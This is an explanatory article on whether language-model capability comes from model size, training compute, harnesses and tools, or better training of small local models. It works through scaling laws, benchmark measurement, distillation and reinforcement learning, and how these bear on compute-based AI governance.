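# Model size, tools and local models as sources of AI capability

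## The question and the terms it needs

A language model is a computer program that takes a piece of text and computes how probable each possible next piece is. Products such as ChatGPT and Claude write their answers by running such a program repeatedly, adding one piece each time. These systems have become much more capable since 2022, and the people who build and study them disagree about why. Some credit the models themselves, which have grown larger and been trained with far more computation. Others credit what developers have added around the models, such as search, the ability to run programs, and software that keeps a model working through a long task. Models that fit on a single gaming graphics card have also reached scores that only the best models in the world reached about a year earlier. How capable models of that size can be matters to people who would rather not send private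 data to a company's servers. It also matters to governments, because their AI rules are often based on the amount of computation used to train a model.

### What a language model is

The pieces of text are called tokens, and they can be short words, parts of longer words or punctuation marks. The program turns each token into a list of numbers, which it multiplies and adds with a very large set of other numbers, called its parameters. "Size" means the number of parameters. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion.

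A model's parameters start out random, and training adjusts them. In the first phase, pretraining, the training software feeds the model text, mostly from the internet, and compares its prediction for each next token with the token that follows. The penalty, or loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right token. A probability of one quarter gives a loss of 1.39, and a probability near one gives a loss near zero. The software then shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. A further phase, reinforcement learning, sets the model tasks such as mathematics problems, grades its attempts, and makes outputs like the high-graded ones more probable.

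Running a trained model to get an answer is called inference. Ordinary inference doesn't change the model's parameters, so the model can draw only on what training left in them and on the text it is given.

In a dense model, every parameter is used to compute every token. A mixture-of-experts model instead has much of its network split into parallel blocks, called experts, and a small router that picks a few of them for each token. The parameters used for a given token are called active parameters. Model names often give both the total and active counts. Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B, for example, has 35 billion parameters, of which about 3 billion are active for any one token. All 35 billion must stay in memory because the router may pick any expert for the next token. The model therefore takes up as much memory as a dense model with 35 billion parameters, but needs roughly as much arithmetic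 per token as a dense model with 3 billion.

### Four things that go by the name of scaling

*Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026), an essay on a machine-learning researcher's blog, describes how the AI industry has talked about "scaling" since GPT-3 while changing what it scales. The word has referred to parameters, training data, training computation and, recently, the computation used when the model answers. According to the essay, clear scaling laws, which are formulas that predict a model's loss, exist only for parameters and the amount of pretraining text. People then treat the other kinds of scaling as if those laws supported them too.

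The essay compares a model's parameters to a telescope's aperture and its training data to the exposure time. A wider aperture or a longer exposure gathers more light and brings out finer detail, which here stands for the rarer and more intricate regularities in text.

Training compute is the total arithmetic that training takes, in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. A common rule of thumb is

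C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters (the active ones, in a mixture-of-experts model) and D is the number of training tokens. The six comes from about two operations per parameter to make each prediction, plus about four to work out the adjustment. A model with 10 billion parameters and 1 trillion training tokens needs 6 × 10²² FLOP. A model of half that size needs exactly as much if it trains on twice the text. Evidence that training compute matters is therefore not yet evidence that size matters, though writers often slide from one to the other. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, speak of models "becoming larger" and measure this by training compute.

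Better methods also get more out of each operation. Effective compute accounts for this by multiplying training compute by the efficiency gains from better algorithms, data and training techniques. Mertens and colleagues estimate that methods shared across the field multiplied effective compute by 7.5 between roughly early 2023 and late 2024.

Inference compute is the number of arithmetic operations a model uses to produce an answer, about two per active parameter for each token. It grows with the length of the output, so a model that writes 20,000 tokens of reasoning before it answers uses about twenty times the compute of the same model writing 1,000. The International AI Safety Report (2026) attributes some of the past year's gains to increasing inference compute, or "inference-time scaling", and notes that developers also continue to train larger models.

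### How to measure capability

The simplest measure is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a way of marking the answers. The result is usually the percentage of correct answers. Percentages are misleading near the top of the scale, where the same improvement adds fewer points. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test across academic subjects, Mertens and colleagues find that ten times the training compute raises the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.79, after a correction for guessing. That would lift a model from 50% to about 69%, but a model already at 90% only to about 95%. Buyers and researchers can learn very little about which model is better from a benchmark on which every good model scores in the nineties.

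Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many benchmarks into one index. It estimates the difficulty of the tests and the ability of the models together, so that models with different sets of scores can be compared on a single scale. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 on this scale and GPT-5 is at 150. Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B, released in April 2026, scores 145.0. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was a frontier model (one of the most capable at its date) when Google released it in March 2025, scores 144.6. The error bands are wide enough that the two are tied. The lag is the time a class of models takes to reach a score that a frontier model has already reached, and for this one pair it is a little over a year. GPT-5.5 Pro, also released in April 2026, scores 161.7. An average of this kind can hide large differences between models, since one that is strong in mathematics and poor at recalling facts may tie with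 one that has the opposite profile.

METR, an evaluation organisation, measures AI models by the length of the tasks they can complete. It estimates how long skilled people need for various tasks, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. A result in minutes or hours is easier to relate to real work than a percentage. But the method needs tasks long enough that the best models fail, and those are slow and expensive to build.

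All these measures reflect the software around the model as well as the model itself, which only produces tokens. Retrieval fetches documents from outside the model and places them in its input. A tool call is a structured request from the model, such as a search query or a piece of code. Outside software executes the request and returns the result as further input. The harness (also called a scaffold) is the software that builds the prompts, runs the tool calls, manages what stays in the model's limited input and determines when to stop. Harness comparisons run the same model in different harnesses to separate the software's effect from the model's.

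*The shift from models to compound AI systems* (Zaharia, Khattab and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of a misleading comparison. Google announced a score of 90.04% for its Gemini model on MMLU, the predecessor of MMLU-Pro, against 86.4% for OpenAI's GPT-4. But Google had sampled 32 chains of reasoning from Gemini for each question and taken the most common answer if enough of them agreed, while the GPT-4 figure came from simpler prompting with five worked examples. With the same five-example prompting, Gemini scored 83.7%, so the sampling procedure added about six points, and without it Gemini was almost three points behind GPT-4. Two models need the same harness and the same inference compute for a difference in score to reflect a difference between the models. Measuring what a harness adds requires keeping the model fixed and changing the harness.

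That is hard because companies often keep the size and training data of their best models secret, and new releases tend to change the model, its reasoning budget and its harness at once.

### Three claims about where capability comes from

Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, which develops Claude, is a prominent advocate of size and training compute as sources of AI capability. In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026), he restated a hypothesis he wrote down in 2017. He says that clever new techniques matter little and that only about seven things matter much: raw compute, the quantity of data, its quality and breadth, the length of training, an objective that can keep scaling, and two conditions that keep the arithmetic numerically stable. He sees reinforcement learning following the same pattern as pretraining. Amodei has a stake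 in this claim because his company spends enormous sums on compute. Even his version of the claim isn't about size alone, since his list includes data quality.

The best independent evidence for his view comes from Mertens and colleagues, who studied 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They attributed differences in MMLU-Pro scores to training compute, release date, developer and a remainder particular to each model. At the frontier, training compute accounts for 80–90% of performance. The top model at the end of the period had nearly 5,000 times the training compute of the top model at the start. The compute figures for closed models are outside estimates, but excluding them did not overturn the result. A more serious limit is that the main analysis excludes reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, because data on their inference compute was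 lacking. These models have lately improved fastest. Epoch AI finds that its index has risen at the frontier by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, against 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. When Mertens and colleagues included ten reasoning models, frontier progress depended less on scale, although scale remained the largest factor.

Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, disputes the whole picture in *On the Slow Death of Scaling*. She calls the link between training compute and performance uncertain and fast-changing, and points to small models that beat much larger ones, such as Llama 3 8B against Falcon 180B. Epoch AI also scores Llama 3 8B higher, at 116.3 to 111.7, though the error bands overlap. The example seriously weakens the idea that more parameters make a better model. It weakens Amodei's position less, because he can answer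 that the smaller model had better data.

Zaharia and colleagues argue that the best results increasingly come from "compound AI systems", which combine several calls to models, retrieval or other tools. In their hypothetical example, a model solves 30% of programming-contest problems. Tripling its training budget might raise that to 35%, while software that draws many attempts from the same model and tests each one might raise it to 80%. Google's AlphaCode 2 used a similar method, generating up to a million candidate programs for one problem and filtering them. Such gains come partly from using more compute at inference. Jared Quincy Davis, one of the co-authors, argued the following year in TWIML AI's *Infrastructure Scaling and Compound AI Systems with Jared Quincy Davis* (2025) that combinations of models can be faster, more accurate and cheaper than a single one.

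*Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (Belcak et al., 2025) argues that small models are powerful enough for most of the steps an agent takes, and are easier to adapt and cheaper to run. An agent is a program in which a model carries out a task through many steps and tool calls, and the paper argues that most of these steps are narrow and repetitive. Developers can improve a small model further by distillation, which means training it on the outputs of a larger one. The paper defines a small model as one that runs on a common consumer device fast enough for a single user, which in 2025 meant most models under 10 billion parameters. A consumer graphics card can now hold a model of up to about 40 billion parameters with quantization, which stores each parameter in fewer bits, so about 40 billion is the more useful bound for "small" today.

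The authors estimate that specialised small models could take over 40%, 60% and 70% of the model calls in three open-source agents. These estimates are judgements based on the kinds of request each agent makes, and the authors report no trial in which a small model took over the work. The authors work for Nvidia, which sells chips for both small models and the largest ones, so it is not obvious which conclusion would benefit the company. They would still use large models for steps that need general reasoning or open-ended conversation.

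These claims are mostly compatible because each makes a different comparison. Amodei asks what raises the best achievable performance, usually on the hardest tasks. Zaharia and colleagues keep the model fixed and change what surrounds it, and they expect developers to do this "in addition to scaling". Belcak and colleagues start with a modest task and look for the cheapest model that can do it. All of these claims could hold for a single coding agent in which a large model plans the change, a small one writes the routine parts, and the harness runs the tests and sends failures back. In the data of Mertens and colleagues, compute drove progress at the frontier, while the training compute needed for a modest MMLU-Pro score of 15% (again corrected for guessing) fell about 50-fold among the major developers.

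The remaining disagreement is about the future. Amodei expects special techniques to matter little as compute grows, while Zaharia and colleagues expect compound systems to stay ahead even as models improve. Both may be right at different times. *AI System to Model Innovation*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, treats innovations in compound systems as early signs of what frontier models will later do, which would mean that the boundary between a model and the system around it keeps moving.

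### Why the answer matters for governance

Training a frontier model takes a large and expensive data centre, so few organisations can do it and a government can find out who they are. In *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, Kembery (2024) uses the term "Big Compute" for the governance approach that relies on this. The approach includes compute thresholds, which attach legal duties to models trained with more than a set amount of compute. If dangerous capability appears only in the largest training runs, and developers keep the resulting parameters to themselves, a regulator can monitor most of that capability by watching a handful of companies. Anyone may download and run the parameters of an open-weight model. People can copy them without telling anyone, and those who run the model locally, on their own device, need no provider who could refuse a request or keep a record. Kembery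 expected small, open and augmented models to weaken the regulator's position. How far they do depends on how much capability fits into the downloaded file, and on how much more its user can add with a harness, tools and longer reasoning.

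## What more parameters and training compute buy

Before a large training run, developers usually train many small models, fit a scaling law to their losses and use it to predict the loss of the large model. Scaling laws estimate how much a model gains from more parameters and from more text, and how best to divide a fixed amount of compute between the two.

### How loss falls with size and data

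Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) published the first widely used scaling laws in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They found that doubling a model's parameters lowers its loss by about 5%, if it has enough text to learn from. Ten times the compute, used efficiently, lowers the loss by about 11%. They advised developers to put most of any extra compute into size. With ten times the compute, a developer would make the model about 5.5 times larger but train it on only 1.8 times as much text.

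Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, came to different advice after training more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters. They described the final loss as

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because the words so far never fully determine the next one. The second term is a penalty for having too few parameters, and the third is a penalty for having seen too little text. The published values are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

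The researchers tested their advice by training Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher, an earlier model from the same company. Chinchilla had a quarter of Gopher's parameters and more than four times as much training text. The table applies the formula to both models and to a hypothetical one with a tenth of Chinchilla's parameters and ten times its training text. Chinchilla and the hypothetical model each need 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP by the 6 × N × D rule. The last column uses a 2024 correction of the formula.

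| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Size penalty | Data penalty | Loss, published fit | Loss, 2024 refit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 0.3 trillion | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.99 | 2.00 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| Hypothetical | 7 billion | 14 trillion | 0.183 | 0.086 | 1.96 | 2.03 |

Gopher has a small size penalty and a large data penalty, so it had too many parameters for the amount of text it was trained on. Chinchilla beat it on a large range of tests. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that size and text should grow in equal proportion, which in practice means about 20 training tokens per parameter, compared with 1.7 for GPT-3. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates that following this advice was equivalent to using 1.75 times the compute for a model the size of GPT-2 and 4 times the compute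 for one the size of PaLM (540 billion parameters).

The disagreement with Kaplan and colleagues came partly from how they trained their small models. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) found that their warm-up, the initial period of training when adjustments are kept small, was too long for those models. With a shorter warm-up and the other settings tuned for each model size, the study's results closely matched those of Hoffmann and colleagues.

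Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original data points from the colours in a chart and found that the published formula fitted them badly. Hoffmann and colleagues had rounded the exponents in their paper, and they later confirmed that their fitting software had stopped before it reached the best values. Refitting the formula to the recovered points gives E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, a = 0.3478 and b = 0.3658.

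A fixed budget is best split when a small percentage increase in size would lower the loss as much as the same percentage increase in text, which happens when a × A/N^a equals b × B/D^b. For Chinchilla, the two sides are 0.028 and 0.046 in the published fit. By that fit, the optimal model would have been smaller than Chinchilla and trained on more text, at about 70 tokens per parameter. In the refit both sides are 0.028, so Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter is optimal. The refit also predicts a higher loss for the hypothetical 7-billion-parameter model than for Gopher, whereas the published fit predicted a lower one. Extra text makes up for missing parameters less well than the published numbers suggest.

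The refit is also inexact, since its value for B has a standard error of about 1,290 and reading losses from colours is accurate only to about 0.01. The ratio of 20 is more reliable than the individual numbers. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) compared three sets of size figures for the original models, which differ by up to 15.2%, and got much the same ratio from each. A newer formula in *Skaling* (2026) predicts loss more accurately in most comparisons, though the older form accounts for 99.5% of the variation in one large set of training runs.

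The returns to compute diminish. According to the refit, ten times the compute, divided well between model size and training text, removes about a third of the loss above E. With ten times Chinchilla's compute, a model with about 230 billion parameters trained on 4.3 trillion tokens would have a loss of 1.92, which is 0.05 lower than Chinchilla's. The next tenfold increase would lower the loss by another 0.035.

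### Why developers train small models for longer

Twenty tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a given training budget, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses, but a developer also has to pay for running the model afterwards. If users generate and submit T tokens over the model's lifetime, the total compute for training and inference is about

6 × N × D + 2 × N × T

A smaller model saves compute on every one of those T tokens. According to the refit, a model with 29 billion parameters and 580 billion training tokens would need about a sixth of the training compute to reach the same loss as the hypothetical 7-billion-parameter model, but four times as much arithmetic for each token it processes. The smaller model's savings make up for its extra training compute after about 11 trillion tokens of use, which takes three years at 10 billion tokens a day and less than four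 months at 100 billion.

Less extreme reductions in model size start saving compute after less use. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (Sardana, Portes and colleagues, 2024) considers a developer who wants the quality of a 13-billion-parameter model and expects 2 trillion tokens of use. Training a 7-billion-parameter model on more text instead saves 17% of the total compute. For the quality of a 30-billion-parameter model and 10 trillion tokens of use, the best choice is a 13.6-billion-parameter model trained on 2.84 times the text, which saves 28%. These percentages depend on the original coefficients, so they probably overstate the savings from smaller models somewhat.

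Sardana and colleagues also checked whether small models keep learning for that long. They trained 47 models with up to 6 billion parameters, training the smallest on up to 10,000 tokens per parameter. The loss kept falling throughout, but more slowly than a formula fitted to ordinary runs would predict.

Meta trained its Llama 3 models on 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per parameter for the 8-billion-parameter version. Llama 2 and Llama 3 both came in a 70-billion-parameter version, but Llama 3 was trained on 7.5 times as much text. On Epoch AI's capability index, the Llama 3 version scores 122.6 and the Llama 2 version scores 113.6. That is a nine-point gain with no increase in parameters, though some of it probably came from better text rather than more text.

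A company that trains a small model for longer to lower its serving costs also produces a better model for people who run models at home on a single graphics card.

### How small changes in loss become benchmark gains

In the published fit, Chinchilla's loss is only slightly lower than Gopher's, equivalent to giving the right token a typical probability of 14.4% instead of 13.6%. But Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, more than seven percentage points above Gopher.

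One reason is that loss is an average over all tokens, and many of those are easy for any model or unpredictable for every model. The improvement can be concentrated in the tokens that carry facts or steps of an argument. Another reason is how tests are scored. On a multiple-choice question, the score changes only when the right option becomes more probable than the wrong ones. A weak model is far from that point on nearly every question, so it can improve a lot without scoring any better. Later, it starts getting many questions right at about the same time, until few are left to gain.

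Accuracy follows an S-shaped curve when plotted against the logarithm of compute, where each step along the axis multiplies compute by the same amount. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) fits the same shape to scores during reinforcement learning, which rise slowly at first, then steeply, then level off. For pretraining, developers often predict the loss from model size and the amount of training text, then convert it to accuracy with a separate S-curve for each benchmark. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) does this with a method from Meta's Llama 3 work.

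The same increase in compute can therefore produce a large gain or almost none, depending on where a model is on the curve. By the slope that Mertens and colleagues found for MMLU-Pro, a tenfold increase adds about 19 points for a model scoring 50% but only about two for a model scoring 2%. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a report that Google DeepMind commissioned, finds recent gains per tenfold increase of 14 percentage points on GPQA, a test of PhD-level science questions, and 19 points on a set of hard mathematics problems.

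Forecasts of benchmark scores are much less reliable than forecasts of loss. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) shows that the two are often closely related, but not always. One reason is that two models trained with equal compute can get different scores if one was trained on text closer to the test, as *Capability Salience Vector* (2025) points out. Across models from many developers, training compute explains only about 45% of the variation in GPQA scores, according to Epoch AI. Forecasts work better for a single training recipe and a task on which models already do better than guessing, according to research reviewed in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026). Nobody has a dependable way to predict when a model will first succeed at a task that all current models fail.

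### One model family at eight sizes

Models from different companies differ in data and methods as well as size. Families of models are better evidence of what size does, because one developer trains several sizes in much the same way. Qwen, Alibaba's model team, began releasing the open-weight Qwen3.5 family in February 2026 and publishes test results in each model's description, or model card. MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA mainly test knowledge, and GPQA tests scientific reasoning. The last two columns show agent tasks, which are fixing real software faults in SWE-bench Verified and doing jobs on a computer's command line in Terminal-Bench 2. These columns cover the three models from 27 to 122 billion parameters.

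| Total parameters | Active parameters | MMLU-Pro | SuperGPQA | GPQA | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion | all | 42.3 | 21.3 | 11.9 | | |
| 2 billion | all | 66.5 | 37.5 | 51.6 | | |
| 4 billion | all | 79.1 | 52.9 | 76.2 | | |
| 9 billion | all | 82.5 | 58.2 | 81.7 | | |
| 27 billion | all | 86.1 | 65.6 | 85.5 | 72.4 | 41.6 |
| 35 billion | 3 billion | 85.3 | 63.4 | 84.2 | 69.2 | 40.5 |
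| 122 billion | 10 billion | 86.7 | 67.1 | 86.6 | 72.0 | 49.4 |
| 397 billion | 17 billion | 87.8 | 70.4 | 88.4 | | |

Size makes a large difference among the smallest models. Going from 0.8 to 4 billion parameters adds 37 points on MMLU-Pro. On GPQA, the smallest model scored below the 25% that guessing would give, so it probably often failed to produce a valid answer. Qwen also tested the two smallest models on BFCL-V4, which measures tool calls, and they scored 25.3 and 43.6.

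Above 9 billion parameters, the gains look small on MMLU-Pro and GPQA and larger on SuperGPQA, largely because scores on the first two are already closer to 100%. Qwen's 9-billion-parameter model gets 17.5% of MMLU-Pro questions wrong and its largest model gets 12.2% wrong, a reduction of 30%. The reduction is 29% on SuperGPQA and 37% on GPQA, using Alibaba Cloud's figure for the largest model on GPQA. On all three tests, the largest model, which is 44 times larger, makes roughly a third fewer mistakes.

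Mixture-of-experts models help separate the effect of total size from that of arithmetic per token. The dense 27-billion-parameter model beats the one with 35 billion total and 3 billion active parameters on all five tests. The model with 122 billion total and 10 billion active parameters beats the dense one on four of the five, with less than half the arithmetic per token. So total and active parameters both contribute. *Alibaba's latest flagship models are open-weights MoE performers*, a summary of the release, finds the same ranking on most of the language tests.

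The agent results are too few to support firm conclusions. The 122-billion-parameter model scores almost eight points higher than the dense 27-billion-parameter one on Terminal-Bench 2, but the two are level on SWE-bench Verified.

Within a family, a larger model trained on the same text also uses more training compute, so the table doesn't separate the effects of parameters and compute. Some developers distil their smaller models from larger ones, which would narrow the differences. Qwen ran these tests itself, and SemiAnalysis' *Qwen 3.5* warns that each vendor reports scores from its own harness, which is a bigger problem for comparisons between companies than within one family.

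Epoch AI's index covers two members of the family, as hosted by Alibaba, and the gain from greater size looks modest there too. The version with 397 billion parameters scores 147.2 and the one with 35 billion scores 144.0. The error bands overlap, and at the frontier's recent pace, 3.2 points is less than three months of progress. In older families, too, the gains shrink as models get larger. Meta's Llama 3.1 scores 115.4 with 8 billion parameters, 125.5 with 70 billion and 129.0 with 405 billion.

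### How large the frontier models are

The best models grew very quickly until 2023. GPT-1 had 117 million parameters and GPT-3 had 175 billion. The Decoder's *Large language models aren't so large anymore, AI analysts estimate* notes that OpenAI stopped disclosing the number with GPT-4. The usual figure of 1.8 trillion is an outside estimate. In April 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, compared the race for parameters to the old race for faster processor clocks, which had stalled.

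The models that followed GPT-4 were probably much smaller. In *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, Erdil (2024) estimated from speed and price that GPT-4o had around 200 billion parameters and Claude 3.5 Sonnet around 400 billion. OpenAI charged $60 per million output tokens for the original GPT-4 and $10 for GPT-4o, which it served at 100 to 150 tokens a second. A model as large as GPT-4 could not comfortably run that fast on the chips of the time. Erdil says his estimate for GPT-4o could be wrong by a factor of two, since nobody outside OpenAI knows its profit margin.

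Erdil gives several reasons for the fall in model size. Demand jumped after ChatGPT, which made cheap inference more valuable. Developers moved from Kaplan's advice to Hoffmann's, which could shrink models only once. They also distilled large models into smaller ones and wanted fast models that could write long reasoning before answering. Erdil expected the next generation to return to about GPT-4's size or slightly exceed it.

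Anyone can count the parameters in an open-weight model's file. Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in January 2026, has 1 trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active for each token. It takes up more than five times as much memory as GPT-3 but needs less than a fifth of the arithmetic per token. Qwen's largest model has 397 billion parameters, of which 17 billion are active. Open models have therefore grown in total size while the computation per token has stayed low.

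Outsiders still have to infer the size of closed models from indirect evidence, such as speed, price and tests of obscure facts, which larger models tend to remember better. Epoch AI's *Models over 1e25 FLOP* also looked for candidates among models that matched the benchmark scores of models known to have exceeded that amount of training compute. This is a reasonable way to find large models, but the scores can't then serve as independent evidence that compute produced the capability.

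### Has pretraining stopped paying?

Many people began to say so after OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025. It was probably OpenAI's largest training run up to then, but the response was unenthusiastic. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer in *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that OpenAI believed GPT-4.5 was worse at programming than a smaller Anthropic model. OpenAI released GPT-5 six months later. In *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), Epoch AI judges that GPT-5 very likely took less compute to train, which would make it the first GPT model to use less than its predecessor. OpenAI has not published the training compute for either model. GPT-5 scores higher on Epoch AI's index, with 150 against 137.6 for GPT-4.5.

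Epoch AI attributes the reversal to post-training, the phase after pretraining, which includes reinforcement learning. Developers had typically used a hundred times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. New methods for training reasoning models then let them reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining. In Epoch AI's illustration, a developer who had spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training could get an equally good model by spending $20 million on pretraining and the same $2 million on post-training. The tenfold figure is based on limited data and varies between benchmarks. OpenAI also had little time, and the new methods were easier to develop on a smaller model.

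Kimi K2, an earlier Moonshot model from July 2025, is perhaps the hardest model to explain if capability comes mainly from pretraining compute. A commenter in the online discussion *How to update if pre-training is dead* estimates that its pretraining took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 100 to 200 times less than GPT-4.5. It scores 140.6 on the index, and the two models' error bands overlap, so they are probably about equal. Better data, a more efficient design and heavier post-training could each explain part of this. The compute figure for GPT-4.5 is a guess, but even if it is several times too high, the difference in compute between the two models would still be very large.

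A model can score lower than one built with a newer method and still perform as well as its training compute would predict. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, tmychow drew a trend through eight Llama 3 models from 2024, with 1 to 405 billion parameters, and extended it to a model with ten times the pretraining compute of GPT-4. GPT-4.5 landed on or above the trend. Epoch AI reaches a similar conclusion in *AI in 2030*. GPT-4.5 scores about 20 points higher than GPT-4o on GPQA and 26 points higher on the mathematics problems, somewhat more than a tenfold increase in compute usually brings. Some of that gain surely came from improvements in OpenAI's methods rather than from compute, but there is no sign of a scaling law breaking down.

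*The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns* (Shukla, 2025) projects that each further tenfold increase in compute will soon add less than one point on MMLU-Pro. The projected curve is based on two models and levels off near 95%, so gains have to shrink as scores approach that level. The slowdown mostly reflects the test, on which good models already score close to the maximum. The paper also uses 0.34 as the exponent for compute, but in the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues this is the exponent for the number of parameters, and the corresponding exponent for compute is about 0.15.

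The better reply to the sceptics is that the results of post-training depend on the model it starts from. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) reports that, among models that differed in size and pretraining text, those with lower pretraining loss consistently scored higher after the same amount of reinforcement learning. The relation was looser before reinforcement learning began and became more regular as the amount of reinforcement learning increased. A model that scores poorly straight after pretraining may therefore have an advantage that shows up after later training. If this holds for the largest models, a developer who neglects either pretraining or reinforcement learning gets less from the other.

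Post-training's cost advantage was also bound to shrink. Tripling it cost little when it made up about 1% of the training budget. Epoch AI wrote in September 2025 that post-training could not keep growing at its recent rate for much more than a year, because tripling it would soon cost almost as much as tripling the whole budget. Epoch therefore expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-5 and probably more than GPT-4.5. OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, but the forecast can't be confirmed without a disclosed compute figure.

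The resources for larger training runs have clearly become harder to obtain. Epoch AI finds this version of the "wall" compelling, since larger runs need more chips, electricity and good text, and public text could run out before 2027. It expects synthetic data and other media to fill the gap, and projects that the largest models of 2030 will use 1,000 times the compute of the leading models at the time of its report. Under the refitted law, a thousandfold increase in compute would remove about 70% of the loss above the floor, provided that the supply of useful text, or a good substitute, keeps pace.

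## Why small models now match older large ones, and what they still lack

Developers now need far fewer parameters to reach a given benchmark score than they did a year or two ago. Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B, for example, ties with Gemini 2.5 Pro on Epoch AI's index. Better training text, distillation and reinforcement learning explain much of this change. By two estimates, the size needed for a fixed score falls about tenfold a year. But on tests of obscure facts, small models from 2026 do hardly better than models of the same size from 2023.

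### How training gets more out of each parameter

Raw web text includes a lot of spam, repetition and page menus, and a small model uses some of its limited capacity learning to predict them. Developers therefore remove duplicates and low-quality pages. They also train on much more text than before. Meta trained Llama 3 on over ten times as much text as its first Llama models.

Large models can also write training text, which developers call synthetic data. A large model might turn a web page into a clear explanation or write exercises with worked solutions, and the developer then discards solutions that fail a check, such as programs that don't run. Synthetic text can include all the steps behind a result, which published text often omits, and a small model learns a series of easy steps more readily than a single hard one. But synthetic exercises can closely resemble the questions in a benchmark,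 in which case training on them raises the model's score more than its skill.

In distillation, a large model (the teacher) helps to train a small one (the student). Ordinary text shows the student only which token came next. The teacher gives a probability for every token that could have come next, which is much more information. For each position in the text, the training software computes

loss = −Σ p × ln q

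where p is the teacher's probability for a token, q is the student's, and the sum runs over all tokens. Suppose the teacher gives three tokens probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, while the student gives them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The loss is 0.89. It would fall to its minimum of 0.80 if the student's probabilities matched the teacher's, so the software adjusts the student's parameters in that direction and leaves the teacher unchanged.

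This method needs the teacher's full probabilities, which outsiders usually can't get for a closed model. They can still collect the teacher's written answers and train the student on them as ordinary text. In a third version, on-policy distillation, the student writes the answer and the teacher scores each token, so the student gets corrections on its own mistakes.

Problem-solving methods transfer well because the same patterns recur in thousands of answers. A rare fact transfers only if the teacher's output includes it and the student has room to store it. Mistakes seem to transfer too. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) compared many models' wrong answers to questions about obscure facts. Models from different companies almost never gave the same wrong answer, but Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 did so with each of four other models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B, on 36–50% of the questions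 both got wrong. Li thinks Baidu may have trained ERNIE on the outputs of several models, though he has no direct evidence.

*Densing Law of LLMs* (Xiao, Cai and colleagues, 2024) gives a reason for caution about distillation. The researchers compared several small models with the larger ones they were distilled or cut down from. Only Google's Gemma 2 9B had more capability per parameter than its original. The researchers suspect that the others weren't trained for long enough. A small model could fall short of its teacher by this measure and still be better than it would have been without one, so the comparison doesn't show that distillation is useless.

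Reinforcement learning works best on tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics problems with a known answer or code with tests. The model makes several attempts at each task, and the checker grades each attempt 1 or 0. In a common version, the training software weights each attempt by its grade minus the average grade for that task. If two of eight attempts are right, the average is 0.25, so each right attempt gets a weight of +0.75 and each wrong one a weight of −0.25. The software then makes attempts with positive weights more probable and those with negative weights less probable. If all eight are wrong, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from that task. Developers therefore often distil a small model first, so that it gets some attempts right. A right-or-wrong grade carries at most one bit of information, so reinforcement learning is a poor way to teach thousands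 of unrelated facts.

Two of Alibaba's open models show the combined effect. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and used roughly a tenth of the training compute. The two were about equally capable after pretraining. After reasoning training, the newer model was clearly better than the finished version of the older one. But it wrote so much more text per answer that it cost more to run on the same tests, even though the price per token was similar.

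### The Densing Law

Xiao and colleagues call capability per parameter "density" and define it as

density = effective size ÷ actual size

A model's effective size is the number of parameters a reference model would need to get the same score. Its density is its effective size divided by its actual size, so a 4-billion-parameter model that scores as well as a 12-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 3.

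To work out effective sizes, the researchers trained six small reference models with 5 million to 828 million parameters and fitted a scaling law to their loss on the correct answers to benchmark questions. Most of these models could only guess on the benchmarks, so the researchers used stronger models to fit an S-curve that converts loss into a score. They then ran both formulas backwards for each model they wanted to measure, using the S-curve to turn its score into a loss and the scaling law to find the size of a reference model, trained on 1 trillion tokens, that would have the same loss.

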